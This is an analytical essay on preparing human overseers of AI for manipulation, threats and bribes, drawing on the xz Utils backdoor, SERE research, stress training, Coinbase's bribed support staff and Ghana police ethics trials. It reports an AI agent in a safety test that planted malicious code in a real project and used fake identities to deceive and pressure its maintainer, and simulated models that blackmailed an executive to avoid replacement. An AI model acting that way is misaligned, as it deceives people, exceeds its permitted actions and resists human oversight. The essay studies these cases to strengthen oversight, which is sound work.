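Open-source maintainers approve real work, unlike the volunteers who argued with chatbots. Anyone can propose changes to an open-source program, and a maintainer decides which ones to accept. An engineer who approves an AI agent's work has a similar job, because both review someone else's work and a bad approval can harm people who never saw the request. In 2022, apparent strangers pressured the maintainer of a program called xz Utils, who gave an attacker control over its code. In July 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to press another maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

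### The tired volunteer and the helpful newcomer

xz Utils compresses files, and many versions of Linux include it. Lasse Collin was looking after it as an unpaid volunteer when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a first small improvement in October 2021. Russ Cox (2024) reconstructed what followed, largely from the project's public emails, in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

Tan's early contributions were harmless, even in retrospect. In April 2022, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar complained that one of them was still waiting to be accepted and that contributions sat on the mailing list for years. Collin had accepted four of Tan's changes by then. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the program. Collin apologised the same day for being slow, wrote that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might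 take on a bigger role.

The complaints then became personal. Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems and other things limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health, then used it as a reason for Collin to hand over part of the work. On June 29, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

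By the end of 2022, Tan could change the program without anyone's approval. In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux machines without logging in. Other unknown accounts then urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release, and Debian did.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, discovered the attack while trying to make his computer run faster. He noticed a program using more processing power than expected and traced the problem to xz. He warned the public on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first release with the backdoor. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora.

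Kumar and Ens were probably false identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data. Evan Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, likewise found no trace of either account outside discussions of xz. Nobody has publicly established who ran the accounts.

Cox concludes that the pressure worked. It probably helped, but Collin had suggested a bigger role for Tan after only one complaint from Kumar and one question from Ens. He also wrote that he had thought for a long time about finding a co-maintainer, which was difficult because that person would need skill, time and a lasting interest in the program. Tan seemed to have all three. Collin might have handed over the same authority without the complaints, perhaps a few months later.

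### Workload and isolation

Collin's workload made him easier to pressure because it had left him with a backlog of unanswered emails, so the complaints were partly true. A maintainer with more time could have answered Kumar by clearing the backlog, but Collin could only keep disappointing people or accept help, and Tan was the one offering it. Cox lists only seven messages from Kumar and Ens in two months, so it may not take much pressure to influence someone who already feels guilty about falling behind.

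Isolation would have made the complaints harder for Collin to judge. In the published emails, no colleague reviews the handover with him or asks who Kumar and Ens are. A few fake accounts can supply most of the opinions a lone maintainer hears, and he may mistake them for the view of his users. Boehs quotes a programmer known as Glyph, who blamed the industry for letting whole products depend on one overworked person without giving them money or practical help.

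This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one man's emails, which people read after they knew about the backdoor. The day after the disclosure, Russ Allbery (2024) warned in a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that anyone can fall for social engineering and that the critical moments look obvious only in retrospect. Tired maintainers also hand projects to honest newcomers, and many projects would die if they didn't. A rested maintainer with three colleagues might also have trusted Tan after seeing more than a year of Tan's good work.

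An engineer with a long queue of agent requests is in a similar position. If a contractor she has known for a few months offers to take half of them, she has good reason to accept, and her manager may be pleased that the queue is moving.

### An AI agent that pressed a maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed the second case in its *Incident Report* (2026) on August 4. AISI had run a hacking exercise for AI agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

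In the worst episode, a Mythos 5 agent mistook an unrelated open-source project for a way to complete the exercise. It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into real systems, but those agents had not set out to deceive people, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

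Sinan Can Demir, a student, was the first person known to have raised the alarm. He told Reuters (2026) that he was looking for software projects to help with because companies had turned him down for more than 20 internships. He noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation, then used a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to agree that the code was clean.

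Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he still ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help evaluate it, and that both checks supported his suspicion. He thought he was arguing with a human hacker, but this mistake did no harm because he only needed to find out what the code did.

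The agent's arguments may have failed with Demir because he could test the code instead of judging which account sounded more honest. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded skilled humans mostly concerned political opinions, which nobody can check quickly.

Much less is known about the maintainer. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code, but Reuters found that the maintainer came to agree with Demir after his warning. The maintainer cited "security reasons" for rejecting the change, and Reuters could not reach them for comment. The maintainer might have found the code without help or been about to accept it.

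The agent also emailed the maintainer under false names. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's post for the security company Socket, reports that AISI could not establish whether anyone opened these emails. Some of the pressure may therefore never have reached the maintainer, so the refusal is weak evidence that a maintainer can resist persuasion by AI.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access, and in some runs it had wrongly told them that the intended way into the network was off limits. AISI does not know how far the agent registered that its targets were real. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Simon Willison (2026) similarly called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions in his blog post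 *Incident Report*.

These objections matter for estimating how often agents will behave like this in ordinary use, but less for deciding what a maintainer should do, because a false identity is just as misleading whether a person, a misconfigured agent or a criminal's agent created it.

### A decision about a person or about code

The two maintainers faced different decisions under different conditions.

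| | xz Utils | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to the attacker | 14 months from first contribution to control over the code | One run of 34.5 hours |
| Decision | Whether to give a person lasting authority | Whether to accept one change |
| Maintainer's workload | Too heavy, by his own account | Unknown |
| Support before the decision | None visible in the emails | A public warning from a student |
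| What checking the work would have shown | Nothing wrong | Malicious code |

The agent ran for 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). It spent part of that time on research, so the maintainer was under pressure for less than the full run. The agent had no time to build up a record of good work as Tan did, although another agent could if left running for a year.

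The kind of decision Collin faced probably mattered most, because he had to judge Tan's intentions and could inspect only Tan's code. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry by a foundation that supports open-source projects, traces the attack to someone who became a maintainer through a long effort to subvert the project. Checking Tan's early work more carefully would have given Collin more reason to trust Tan.

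People who oversee AI make both kinds of decision. The engineer who supervises the invoice agent might approve one payment, which she can compare with an invoice. She might also let the agent make all future payments under 5,000 dollars without asking, or add a colleague to the list of people who can approve payments. Six months of correct payments are good evidence about the next ordinary payment, but weaker evidence about what the agent will do once nobody checks.

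### What training could change

Training could teach overseers to handle standing permissions differently from single requests. The engineer can approve a payment after checking the invoice. Before granting a standing permission, she would ask what the worst possible user could do with it, however well she knows the person or agent asking. She might then limit it to one month or to suppliers the company has paid before. Collin could similarly have accepted Tan's help with testing and email while keeping the final say over releases, though that would have saved him less work.

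Overseers can also learn to discount support from people they can't identify. In both cases, one attacker apparently used several accounts to make a demand look widely shared. Overseers can't check a stranger's identity by calling back if they have no known number to call, so the simplest rule is to give such opinions no weight. The German engineer's claim to have reviewed the code should have carried no weight, however reasonable it sounded. An employer could run a drill in which three unfamiliar accounts endorse a request, and see whether the overseer asks who they are.

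One maintainer proposed a stricter rule in a forum post, *the lesson I'm choosing to take from xz, as an oss maintainer*. Maintainers should immediately tell anyone who applies pressure or guilt "no, for security reasons". The rule is easy to remember and spares a tired person an argument. But honest users also complain when a program they rely on stops improving. The published emails also show Kumar and Ens applying the pressure while Tan was helpful, so Collin could have refused both complainers and still promoted Tan. A better rule would be for maintainers to always delay granting authority when they are under pressure, so that nobody receives it while unknown people are demanding it.

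Overseers can also be taught Demir's method of running suspect code in an isolated environment instead of debating it with whoever wrote it. Most employers would want a security team to run the test, because it needs some technical skill and suitable equipment, and poor isolation could let an attacker in.

Training can do little about workload. A course can teach an overseer to tell her manager that she is falling behind, which is safer than telling strangers, as Collin did. But the manager then has to hire someone or reduce the number of requests. If he does neither, the course has only added to her workload. She also needs a colleague to consult, because her employer can't rely on outsiders happening to look, as Demir and Freund did.

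AISI says similarly of its own case that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. Sean Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning about approvals that depend on one person's judgement. Two-person approval is the obvious remedy, but it fails if the attacker becomes one of the two approvers, as Tan could have. Gooding adds that overstretched projects may struggle if agents try this on many of them at once. The person or group behind Tan spent more than two years on xz, while the agent made its attempt within two days.

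### Why the two cases can't settle the matter

The maintainers' situations differed in too many ways to tell which difference decided the outcome. If one of those 20 companies had hired Demir and he had spent the last week of July at work, the maintainer might have accepted the code, even with the same workload, skill and character. People would now cite the case as proof that AI agents can overwhelm a human reviewer.

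Nor do the cases show how much training helps, because nobody has reported whether either maintainer had any.

The attempts that become public are also an unusual selection. The xz attack became known because Freund noticed a slowdown, and the agent's because AISI was monitoring its own systems. An attacker who took over a project and stayed hidden would not appear in any comparison. Most maintainers who refuse a pushy stranger never write about it. One exception is an April 2024 alert from two open-source foundations, OpenJS and OpenSSF, about what Openwall (2024), which hosts a security mailing list, summarised as a "failed credible takeover attempt". The Record reports that AISI has begun searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour by agents. That search may show how often agents try to deceive people during tests, but not how often maintainers give in.

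## Coercion: training for threats, blackmail and orders from above

Nobody threatened the two open-source maintainers, who risked only an unpleasant email if they refused. An overseer who receives a threat may have to either approve something she shouldn't or risk her job, her marriage or her son's safety. Training can make people less anxious and help them do a task better under stress, but none of the studies below tested whether it stops them from giving in to a threat. Employers would probably gain more from training people to get help quickly and arranging approvals so that one frightened person can't do much harm.

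### Mock captivity

A military course in survival, evasion, resistance and escape (SERE) is the closest thing to realistic training against coercion. The US armed forces require it of people at high risk of capture. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, a study of trainees, describes a two-week version. After a week of classes and several days outdoors, instructors "capture" the trainees and hold them for several more days, with mock interrogations in which they practise what they have learned. One aim is to help them resist stress in future.

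It is hard to test whether the course achieves this. *"Enhanced" interrogation of detainees*, an article about psychologists' part in interrogations, quotes the view that SERE "rests on the belief" that controlled pain and humiliation prepare people for real captivity. To check that belief, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained captives, but few people are captured, and the military trains those it considers most at risk of capture.

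Charles Morgan, a psychiatrist at Yale, has used these courses to study how people think under extreme stress. *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013) describes the interrogation at a US Navy school. About 12 hours after arriving in a mock prison camp, each trainee spends half an hour alone with an instructor they have never met. The instructor makes the trainee look him in the eye, and may slap them, punch them in the stomach or slam them into a wall. Trainees' stress hormones rise more than those of first-time skydivers.

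### Recognising an interrogator

*Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered* (Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues, 2004) tested whether trainees could later recognise their interrogators. When trainees looked at photographs one after another, 49% were right about a high-stress interrogation and 76% about a low-stress one, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New resource study finds high risk of error in eyewitness identification*. Trainees who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

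More stress may not always worsen recognition. *Non-linear effects of stress on eyewitness memory* reports an experiment in which people under medium stress did best, and those under low and high stress did no better or worse than each other.

The 2013 experiment tested how easily false information could change what trainees remembered. Morgan and colleagues randomly assigned 861 trainees to four groups. One group got no false information. Another filled in a questionnaire with misleading questions, such as a request to describe the telephone in an interrogation room that had none. A third saw a misleading photograph. The fourth watched a video about a propaganda lecture they had all attended, and for some of them the researchers had altered the video to show armed instructors.

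| What trainees wrongly reported | Without false information | With false information |
|---|---|---|
| The interrogator wore glasses | 2.5% | 20% |
| The room had a telephone | 10% | 98% |
| The interrogator had a weapon | 3% | 27% |
| A false description of his uniform | 22% | 85% |
| A stranger in a photograph was the interrogator | 53% | 91% |
| Instructors were armed at the lecture | 5% | 51% |

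About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher went into the trainee's cell, handed over a photograph of a man the trainee had never met and asked, among other things, whether the interrogator had provided any food. The researcher implied, but never said, that this man was the interrogator. Later, 65 of the 85 trainees shown the photograph identified him as their interrogator from a set of nine photographs, compared with 13 of 158 in the control group. None of the nine showed a real interrogator, and the researchers had told all the trainees that their interrogator might not be in the set.

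The altered video had its large effect (51%) only when it showed instructors whom the trainees knew. With unfamiliar instructors, the figure was 11%.

Some of these answers may not have been memories. A tired trainee who reads "describe the telephone" may invent one to get through the form, and the researchers had no time to interview people about what they really believed. Everyone in the experiment had also gone through the same interrogation, hunger and lack of sleep. Without an unstressed group, the results can't show that stress made the false information easier to plant.

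These findings matter after an overseer reports a threat. If a man threatens her outside her house, she may remember his face poorly, however sure she feels. If a colleague then shows her a photograph of a contractor he suspects, it could lead her to accuse the wrong person. Training should teach her to write down what happened before discussing it, and to keep any messages. It should also teach the people who take such reports to ask open questions, such as "what did he look like?"

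Neither experiment recorded whether trainees told the interrogator anything they should have withheld, and neither included people who had not taken the course. The experiments therefore don't show whether SERE training prevents anyone from yielding.

A smaller study comes closer to measuring conduct under interrogation. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* summarises this 2001 study, in which Morgan and colleagues took blood and saliva samples from 44 soldiers on a SERE course, while instructors scored how the soldiers handled the interrogation. Soldiers with a larger rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.45), as did those with a larger rise in neuropeptide Y, another substance the body releases under stress (0.58). The score was meant to reflect mental clarity, so it is weak evidence of whether a soldier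 gave in. Still, the results suggest that a pounding heart doesn't mean someone is about to fail, which would be worth telling overseers in advance.

### Stress inoculation training

Civilian employers can't use physical force on their staff, but they could use stress inoculation training, which is milder and has a longer research record. It began in the early 1970s as a treatment for phobias. Like inoculation against persuasion, it takes its name from vaccination, but it prepares people for fear instead of false arguments.

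The training has three phases. In the first, an engineer would learn what stress is and how it may affect her when someone threatens her. In the second, she would learn and rehearse ways of coping, such as slowing her breathing, replacing the thought "I have no choice" with "I call security first", and dialling security's number until she knows it by heart. In the third, she would use these skills under increasing stress. She might talk through a threat with a trainer, then take a call from an actor who threatens her, and finally take another such call at the end of a busy day.

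*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. It reports each effect as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means that training made no difference. The table also gives *d*, the measure used above for phishing training, converted from *r* with a standard formula.

| Outcome | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
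| Anxiety about the particular task | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Anxiety in general at the time | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Performance of the task | 0.30 | 0.6 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person performed better than about 73% of untrained people. This useful gain rests on only 11 comparisons, compared with 40 for general anxiety. Ten of the 11 took place in laboratories, and those ten alone give an *r* of 0.24. The stresses in the 37 studies included exams, public speaking, diving and dental treatment, and none of the studies' titles mentions coercion.

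Acting out a stressful situation improved trainees' performance much more (*r* = 0.48) than imagining it, which hardly helped (0.16). But imagining it reduced their anxiety about the task more (0.61, compared with 0.27 for acting it out). An employer who chose an exercise by asking staff how confident they felt afterwards would therefore probably choose the one that improves performance less.

Adding sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance. Smaller classes improved performance more, and on Saunders and colleagues' trend line the benefit falls to zero at about 15 trainees. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. Too few studies had increased stress gradually for the researchers to test the effect of doing so, although the method's developers consider it a key part of the training.

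A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, covers people who practised under pressure in sport and law enforcement. After the researchers removed one extreme result, the average gain in performance was 0.67 on a scale almost identical to *d*, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.12. They suggest that instructors add pressure to practice instead of relying on more hours. They also call for tests of how long the benefit lasts and how well people perform in real situations.

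Two meta-analyses with similar results make it fairly likely that such practice helps people do difficult things under stress. But a threatened overseer is in a different position from an athlete under pressure, who wants to succeed and is afraid of failing. She may be able to refuse but decide not to because she believes the threat. Making her calmer doesn't change what she stands to lose, so she may still approve the request. Stress training is therefore best used for things she would want to do anyway, such as remembering whom to call, keeping the caller talking and noting his exact words.

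### Blackmail and early reporting

A threat to hurt someone by six o'clock leaves the target little time to get advice. Blackmail usually leaves more, because a blackmailer who reveals the secret has nothing left to threaten with. The target can use that time to get advice if there is someone she can safely tell.

Suppose a man discovers that a contractor who reviews flagged outputs has hidden a gambling debt from his employer. The man threatens to reveal the debt unless the contractor clears one output that looks fairly harmless. If the contractor agrees, the man can also threaten to reveal this breach of duty, which could get the contractor fired even if the debt would not. The next request will be harder to refuse. If the contractor instead reports the first request and his employer does not punish him for the debt, the man can no longer use the debt to threaten him. An employer that dismissed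 people over such debts would give them a reason to fear the blackmailer's threat.

Reporting blackmail at work helps less when the threat is to tell someone other than the employer. In the earlier example, a manager's supposed lover threatens to show their messages to her husband. Her employer can't affect how her husband will react, but it can give the decision about the AI system to someone else, so that the blackmailer gains nothing by pressing her. It can also help her go to the police. She may still reasonably fear that the blackmailer will send the messages out of spite.

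A promise not to punish also needs limits, or someone who had sold private conversations for a year could escape punishment by reporting the buyer. It could cover the embarrassing fact and any small disclosures the employee made before she understood what was happening. For anything worse, the employer could promise only to count an early report in her favour. Staff need to know the exact terms in advance, because a frightened person will assume the worst about vague ones.

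Research on real spies supports this reasoning only indirectly. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offences. Coercion was a motive for seven of the 68 who began before 1980, two of the 74 who began in the 1980s and two of the 67 who began later. It was the only or main motive for five, all in the earliest group. Money was a motive for 37 of the most recent 67, so training about threats should not replace training about bribes.

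Herbig attributes the decline to two changes that made old threats ineffective. Once the Iron Curtain fell, Soviet agents could no longer threaten people's relatives in Eastern Europe. As Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, the threat to reveal that someone was gay lost its force. Early reporting is meant to weaken threats of exposure in the same way on a small scale, because a blackmailer gains little power from a secret that would do little harm if revealed.

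The dates fit this explanation poorly. The number had already dropped to two among people who began spying in the 1980s, but the Berlin Wall didn't fall until November 1989, and Herbig says both pressures disappeared from the 1990s on. The fall from seven people to two could also be chance. The 209 don't include anyone who reported a blackmailer and never spied, so Herbig's figures can't show how often reporting works. To find out, an employer or a government would have to count the blackmail attempts that staff reported and track what happened to those staff.

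A person with no secrets can still be blackmailed. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* describes a Swedish Defence Research Agency study of 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe, 47 of them with links to Russia. A summary of the research on Breached.company mentions an Estonian officer who was blackmailed with a fabricated rape accusation. Someone in his position may not tell his employer for fear of not being believed. The promise should therefore ensure that people who report an accusation don't lose their jobs merely because it was made.

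An AI system could also be the blackmailer. In simulated tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The system may be able to read company email, so an overseer should know someone to whom she can report such a threat by phone or in person.

### Orders from a superior

An order to approve something becomes coercion when the superior backs it with a threat, such as the loss of a job. Most superiors don't need to make the threat explicit. *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* lists reasons why nursing students keep quiet about poor care: fear of retaliation, low status, too little moral courage and a wish to stay on good terms with their mentors. A promise of no retaliation would address only some of these reasons.

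Airlines and hospitals train junior staff to challenge senior ones, but the evidence here comes from hospitals. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* to encourage speaking up describes two studies of anaesthetists. In both, participants attended workshops on ways to speak up and took part in staged medical scenes that gave them a reason to challenge a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthetist. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants spoke up more, but Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant change.

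Even the favourable result is hard to apply to an ordinary working day. Pian-Smith and colleagues had told participants that they would get chances to practise speaking up, and were surprised that the participants did not do better. Such a test measures whether people can challenge a colleague when they know they are expected to, but overseers will get no such notice before a manager pressures them.

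In both studies, participants were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who assists the team from outside the sterile area. Fear of rank can't easily explain this, because the nurse was not their superior. The reviewers suggest that participants did not appreciate the nurse's role. Overseers should therefore practise questioning colleagues and contractors as well as managers.

An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, separates behaviour from confidence. Two studies found that junior doctors spoke up more after training. Three others found only that more people felt able to speak up, which is much weaker evidence. The first two may include the study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, so they do not necessarily add to its evidence.

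A junior doctor has to interrupt a surgeon who is already operating, but an overseer can resist a superior by withholding approval. If a head of department presses the engineer to approve a request, she can say "I can't approve this yet, and I've sent it to the security team", and then wait. But he can still approve it himself, if the system lets him, or assign it to someone more compliant. The employer has to remove both options before her training can do much good. It also has to watch what happens to her career, because acting on integrity training may harm it. Trained police officers in Ghana seem to have received fewer promotions for this reason.

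The employer could test this training by having managers press trained and untrained staff for improper approvals, without warning, and comparing how the two groups respond. It would have to tell everyone soon afterwards that the order was a test, or some might conclude that their manager is dishonest.

### Duress signals

A duress signal is a prearranged word or code that an overseer can use to alert colleagues that she is under threat while appearing to obey. In the example where the thief names her son's school, the engineer could enter a second passcode on the approval screen. The screen would show the usual confirmation, but the system would withhold the new permissions from the agent and alert the security team, who would contact the police and the school.

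The attacker may be watching for the result. If the agent normally gets its permissions within seconds and this time nothing happens, he will suspect that she has raised the alarm. The employer can avoid this by delaying every change to payment permissions by, say, two hours. Genuine and coerced approvals will then look the same from outside until the delay ends. Before then, someone must decide whether to release a small payment to protect the boy, and the employer should choose that person in advance.

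False alarms limit how widely a company can use the duress code. If 20 overseers each enter a passcode 200 times a day, and enter the duress code by mistake once in every 10,000 entries, the security team will get a false alarm every two or three days. Before long the team will respond slowly, or phone the overseer to ask whether she meant it, which could be disastrous if the attacker is listening. The company should ask for a passcode only on the few approvals that could do serious damage, and should choose normal and duress codes that are hard to confuse.

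A spoken duress signal is useful for telephone calls and needs no software. It should be a phrase that sounds natural but the overseer would never otherwise use, such as a question about a colleague who does not exist. Both she and the people who might hear it have to practise. If her colleague has forgotten the signal, she will wrongly believe that help is coming, which is worse than having no signal.

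These details come from reasoning about how a signal would have to work, not from trials. An employer could measure the parts that don't require a real threat: how many overseers remember the code after three months, how many enter it correctly during a stressful exercise, and how long the security team takes to act. Attackers may also learn that a company uses such codes, and some may threaten to punish any delay, so the code improves an overseer's chances but can't guarantee anyone's safety.

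### Why refusal is a poor goal

Training could instead aim to produce overseers who refuse whatever the threat. A serious argument for this is that attackers would have no reason to threaten anyone if they knew that nobody would give in, so each person who yields makes threats against her colleagues more likely.

But an attacker can't know what an individual will do, and the fact that she attended a course won't convince him that she'll refuse. If she refuses and he carries out his threat, her son is harmed for the sake of a policy that mainly benefits other people. Few parents would accept that, and an employer has no right to expect it. The military doesn't define success by refusal alone either. Army Study Guide gives the US Defense Department's policy for captives as "survive with honor", and tells captives to keep in touch with one another.

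If training praises only refusal, an overseer who gives in will feel that she has failed and may hide it. The agent then keeps the permissions she approved until someone notices the missing money. If she has been taught that she may give in to protect someone and must report it as soon as she safely can, the company may have minutes or hours to undo the approval.

This works only if the effects of her approval can be reversed. If an approval could kill people, it isn't clear that she should give in even to save her son, and training can't make that choice bearable. Two-person approval would spare her from facing it alone, ideally with a second approver in another place whom the attacker can't easily identify. The employer can also tell outsiders that no employee can approve such a request alone, which gives an attacker less reason to threaten her. He could still threaten both approvers, but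 he would have to find them and keep both from calling for help.

A drill could reflect this by continuing after the trainee gives in. The trainer plays the attacker, the trainee approves the request, and the drill ends only when the security team has cancelled the permissions and someone has reached the school. The employer can then measure how long the response took.

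## Bribery: the Coinbase support agents and the Ghana police trial

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some of its overseas support staff for customers' personal data. The company's monitoring had caught the staff involved, but not in time to stop the theft. Training against bribery aims to make people unwilling to take the money. In the most informative trial, traffic police in Ghana received two days of ethics training. The officers seem to have cheated less in a game 20 months later, but signs of better work on the road faded within months. Neither the support staff nor the police oversaw AI.

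### What the bribes bought

On May 11, 2025, someone emailed Coinbase, claimed to have customers' account information and internal documents, and demanded money not to publish them. In a filing with the US financial regulator a few days later, Coinbase (2025) said that the sender appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support jobs outside the United States to collect the information. Fortune (2025) reported that the sender wanted $20 million, which Coinbase refused to pay.

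The support staff needed access to customer data to do their jobs, but they could not see passwords or move customers' money. The stolen data included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories. The criminals used it to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency, so the bribes made their social engineering more convincing.

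The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). Some of the staff worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Coinbase dated the campaign to December 2024 and made a preliminary estimate that it would cost $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers who had sent money to the criminals. That is roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each affected customer.

In the months before the email, Coinbase's security monitoring had found staff opening data without a business reason, and the company had fired them immediately. It concluded that these incidents were all part of one campaign only after the email arrived. Firing one agent does little to stop a briber who can pay another. An employer who catches a bribed overseer should therefore try to find out who paid him and which colleagues the same person has approached.

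### Support agents and AI reviewers

Contractors who review flagged AI outputs are in a similar position to these agents, since they also work for outside firms and may need to read private conversations. They may never receive warnings about bribes like those OpenAI gives its own employees.

Low pay can make a bribe more tempting. Molly White writes in her newsletter that the Coinbase agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. A criminal who hopes to extort $20 million could offer such an agent several years' pay. AI companies that send review work to places with low wages should expect the same problem.

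A corrupt reviewer may be harder to catch than a corrupt support agent. An agent who opens the accounts of customers who never asked for help leaves an unusual record, and monitoring for such records would also catch a reviewer who copied conversations that weren't assigned to him. But a reviewer bribed to pass a harmful output only has to make one wrong ruling on a case that was assigned to him, which looks like an honest mistake.

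An employer could have a second person recheck a random 5% of a reviewer's rulings. If the reviewer wrongly passed 20 outputs for money, the second person would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If he passed only one, the chance would be 5%, and he could still say he had misjudged it. Random checks are therefore better at catching a reviewer who takes bribes regularly than one who sells a single important decision. The employer could recheck every ruling that an outsider would pay a lot for, if there are few enough of them.

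### When a bribe is worth taking

A simple model helps to compare what training and monitoring can do. A person who is indifferent to risk accepts a bribe if

*B* > *pL* + *m*

where *B* is the bribe, *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is what she loses if she is caught, and *m* is the moral cost. Being indifferent to risk means that she minds a 5% chance of losing $60,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $3,000. The moral cost is the sum that would just make up for her guilt if she were sure that nobody would find out.

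Suppose an engineer has a 5% chance of being caught taking a bribe and would lose $60,000 if she were. Her expected loss, *pL*, is then $3,000. She refuses a $5,000 bribe only if her moral cost exceeds $2,000, and a $50,000 bribe only if it exceeds $47,000.

Training is mainly meant to raise *m*, while monitoring changes *p*. If the engineer's moral cost is $2,000, she will accept anything above $5,000. Training that doubled her moral cost would raise the threshold to $7,000, and monitoring that doubled the chance of catching her would raise it to $8,000. In either case, she would still accept $50,000. To prevent that, monitoring alone would have to catch her more than 80% of the time.

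Narrowing her permissions lowers *B* instead, because a briber who could steal at most $10,000 with her approval won't offer $50,000. This therefore works even if she has no conscience.

The model also suggests why the threat of being fired may not have deterred the Coinbase agents. If an agent earned $5,000 a year and risked only a year's pay, *pL* could not exceed $5,000 even if the company was certain to catch her. The prospect of prosecution would raise *L*, but perhaps not by much if she thought the police in her country would not investigate. The company's loss of at least $180 million isn't in the formula, so it affects her decision only if she would feel guilty about harming the company or its customers.

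Most real people dislike risk and would want more money than the formula gives, but someone with urgent debts might accept less. People also have weaker moral objections to small favours, which is why a patient briber, like the firm that offered the consulting fee, starts with one.

Whether she is deterred depends on how likely she thinks she is to be caught, which may differ from the true chance. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws*, conclude from experimental research that deterrence depends on authorities publicising their enforcement widely. An employer could do this in a training session by describing how it has caught people. But if staff believe the chance is 20% and it is really 5%, an honest account would reduce the expected loss in the example from $12,000 to $3,000. Such an employer should improve its monitoring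 before describing it to staff.

### Ethics training for traffic police

A Ghanaian traffic officer who catches a driver speeding can start a court case or let him go, and the choice may depend on a bribe. *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ethics training would make officers in the Greater Accra region more honest. Surveys cited in the paper found that about a third of Ghanaians who come into contact with the police have to pay a bribe.

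Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery, but a study that followed lorries between Ghana and Burkina Faso found that bribery increased. In the model, a higher salary raises *L*, which makes little difference if officers are almost never caught. The model doesn't explain why bribery would increase.

The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts for the training and used the other 11 as controls. They assigned whole districts because officers work in small teams, and those who attended might have influenced colleagues who did not. Attendance depended on who was free during two weeks in April and May 2019, so only about half of the officers in the treated districts took part.

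The training was meant to revive officers' original reasons for joining the police. On the first day, they described the kind of officer they had once hoped to become and compared that ideal with the average officer today. They also discussed difficult situations. In one, an officer is about to search a car for drugs when the driver, an influential man, phones the officer's supervisor, who asks the officer to let the driver go.

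A week later, the officers returned for a one-day session on changing the police together. They watched a documentary about a Brazilian police force that had reduced corruption, wrote down a personal goal to carry in their wallets, and made up a group dance based on the Māori haka. The trainer, a former Brazilian police inspector, called them "Agents of Change". He sent monthly reminders to their WhatsApp groups for six months, and at a ceremony in December 2019 the police gave each of them a certificate and a lapel pin. No reward or punishment depended on how they behaved afterwards.

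### The coin-flip game

The researchers interviewed 412 officers by phone in December 2020, about 20 months after the training. At the end of the call, each officer tossed a coin four times in private and reported the number of tails. Every reported tail earned 10 cedis (about $1.70), slightly less than an hour's pay.

Nobody could tell whether a particular officer had lied, because an honest officer can toss four tails by chance. But the researchers could compare a group's reports with what honest tossing would produce. In the control districts, 61% of officers reported more than two tails, compared with the 31% expected if everyone had been honest.

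| Result | Honest tossing | Control districts | Effect of being in a treated district | Effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two tails | 31% | 61% | −10.9 points | −23.3 points |
| Exactly three tails | 25% | 46% | −8.0 points | −17.3 points |
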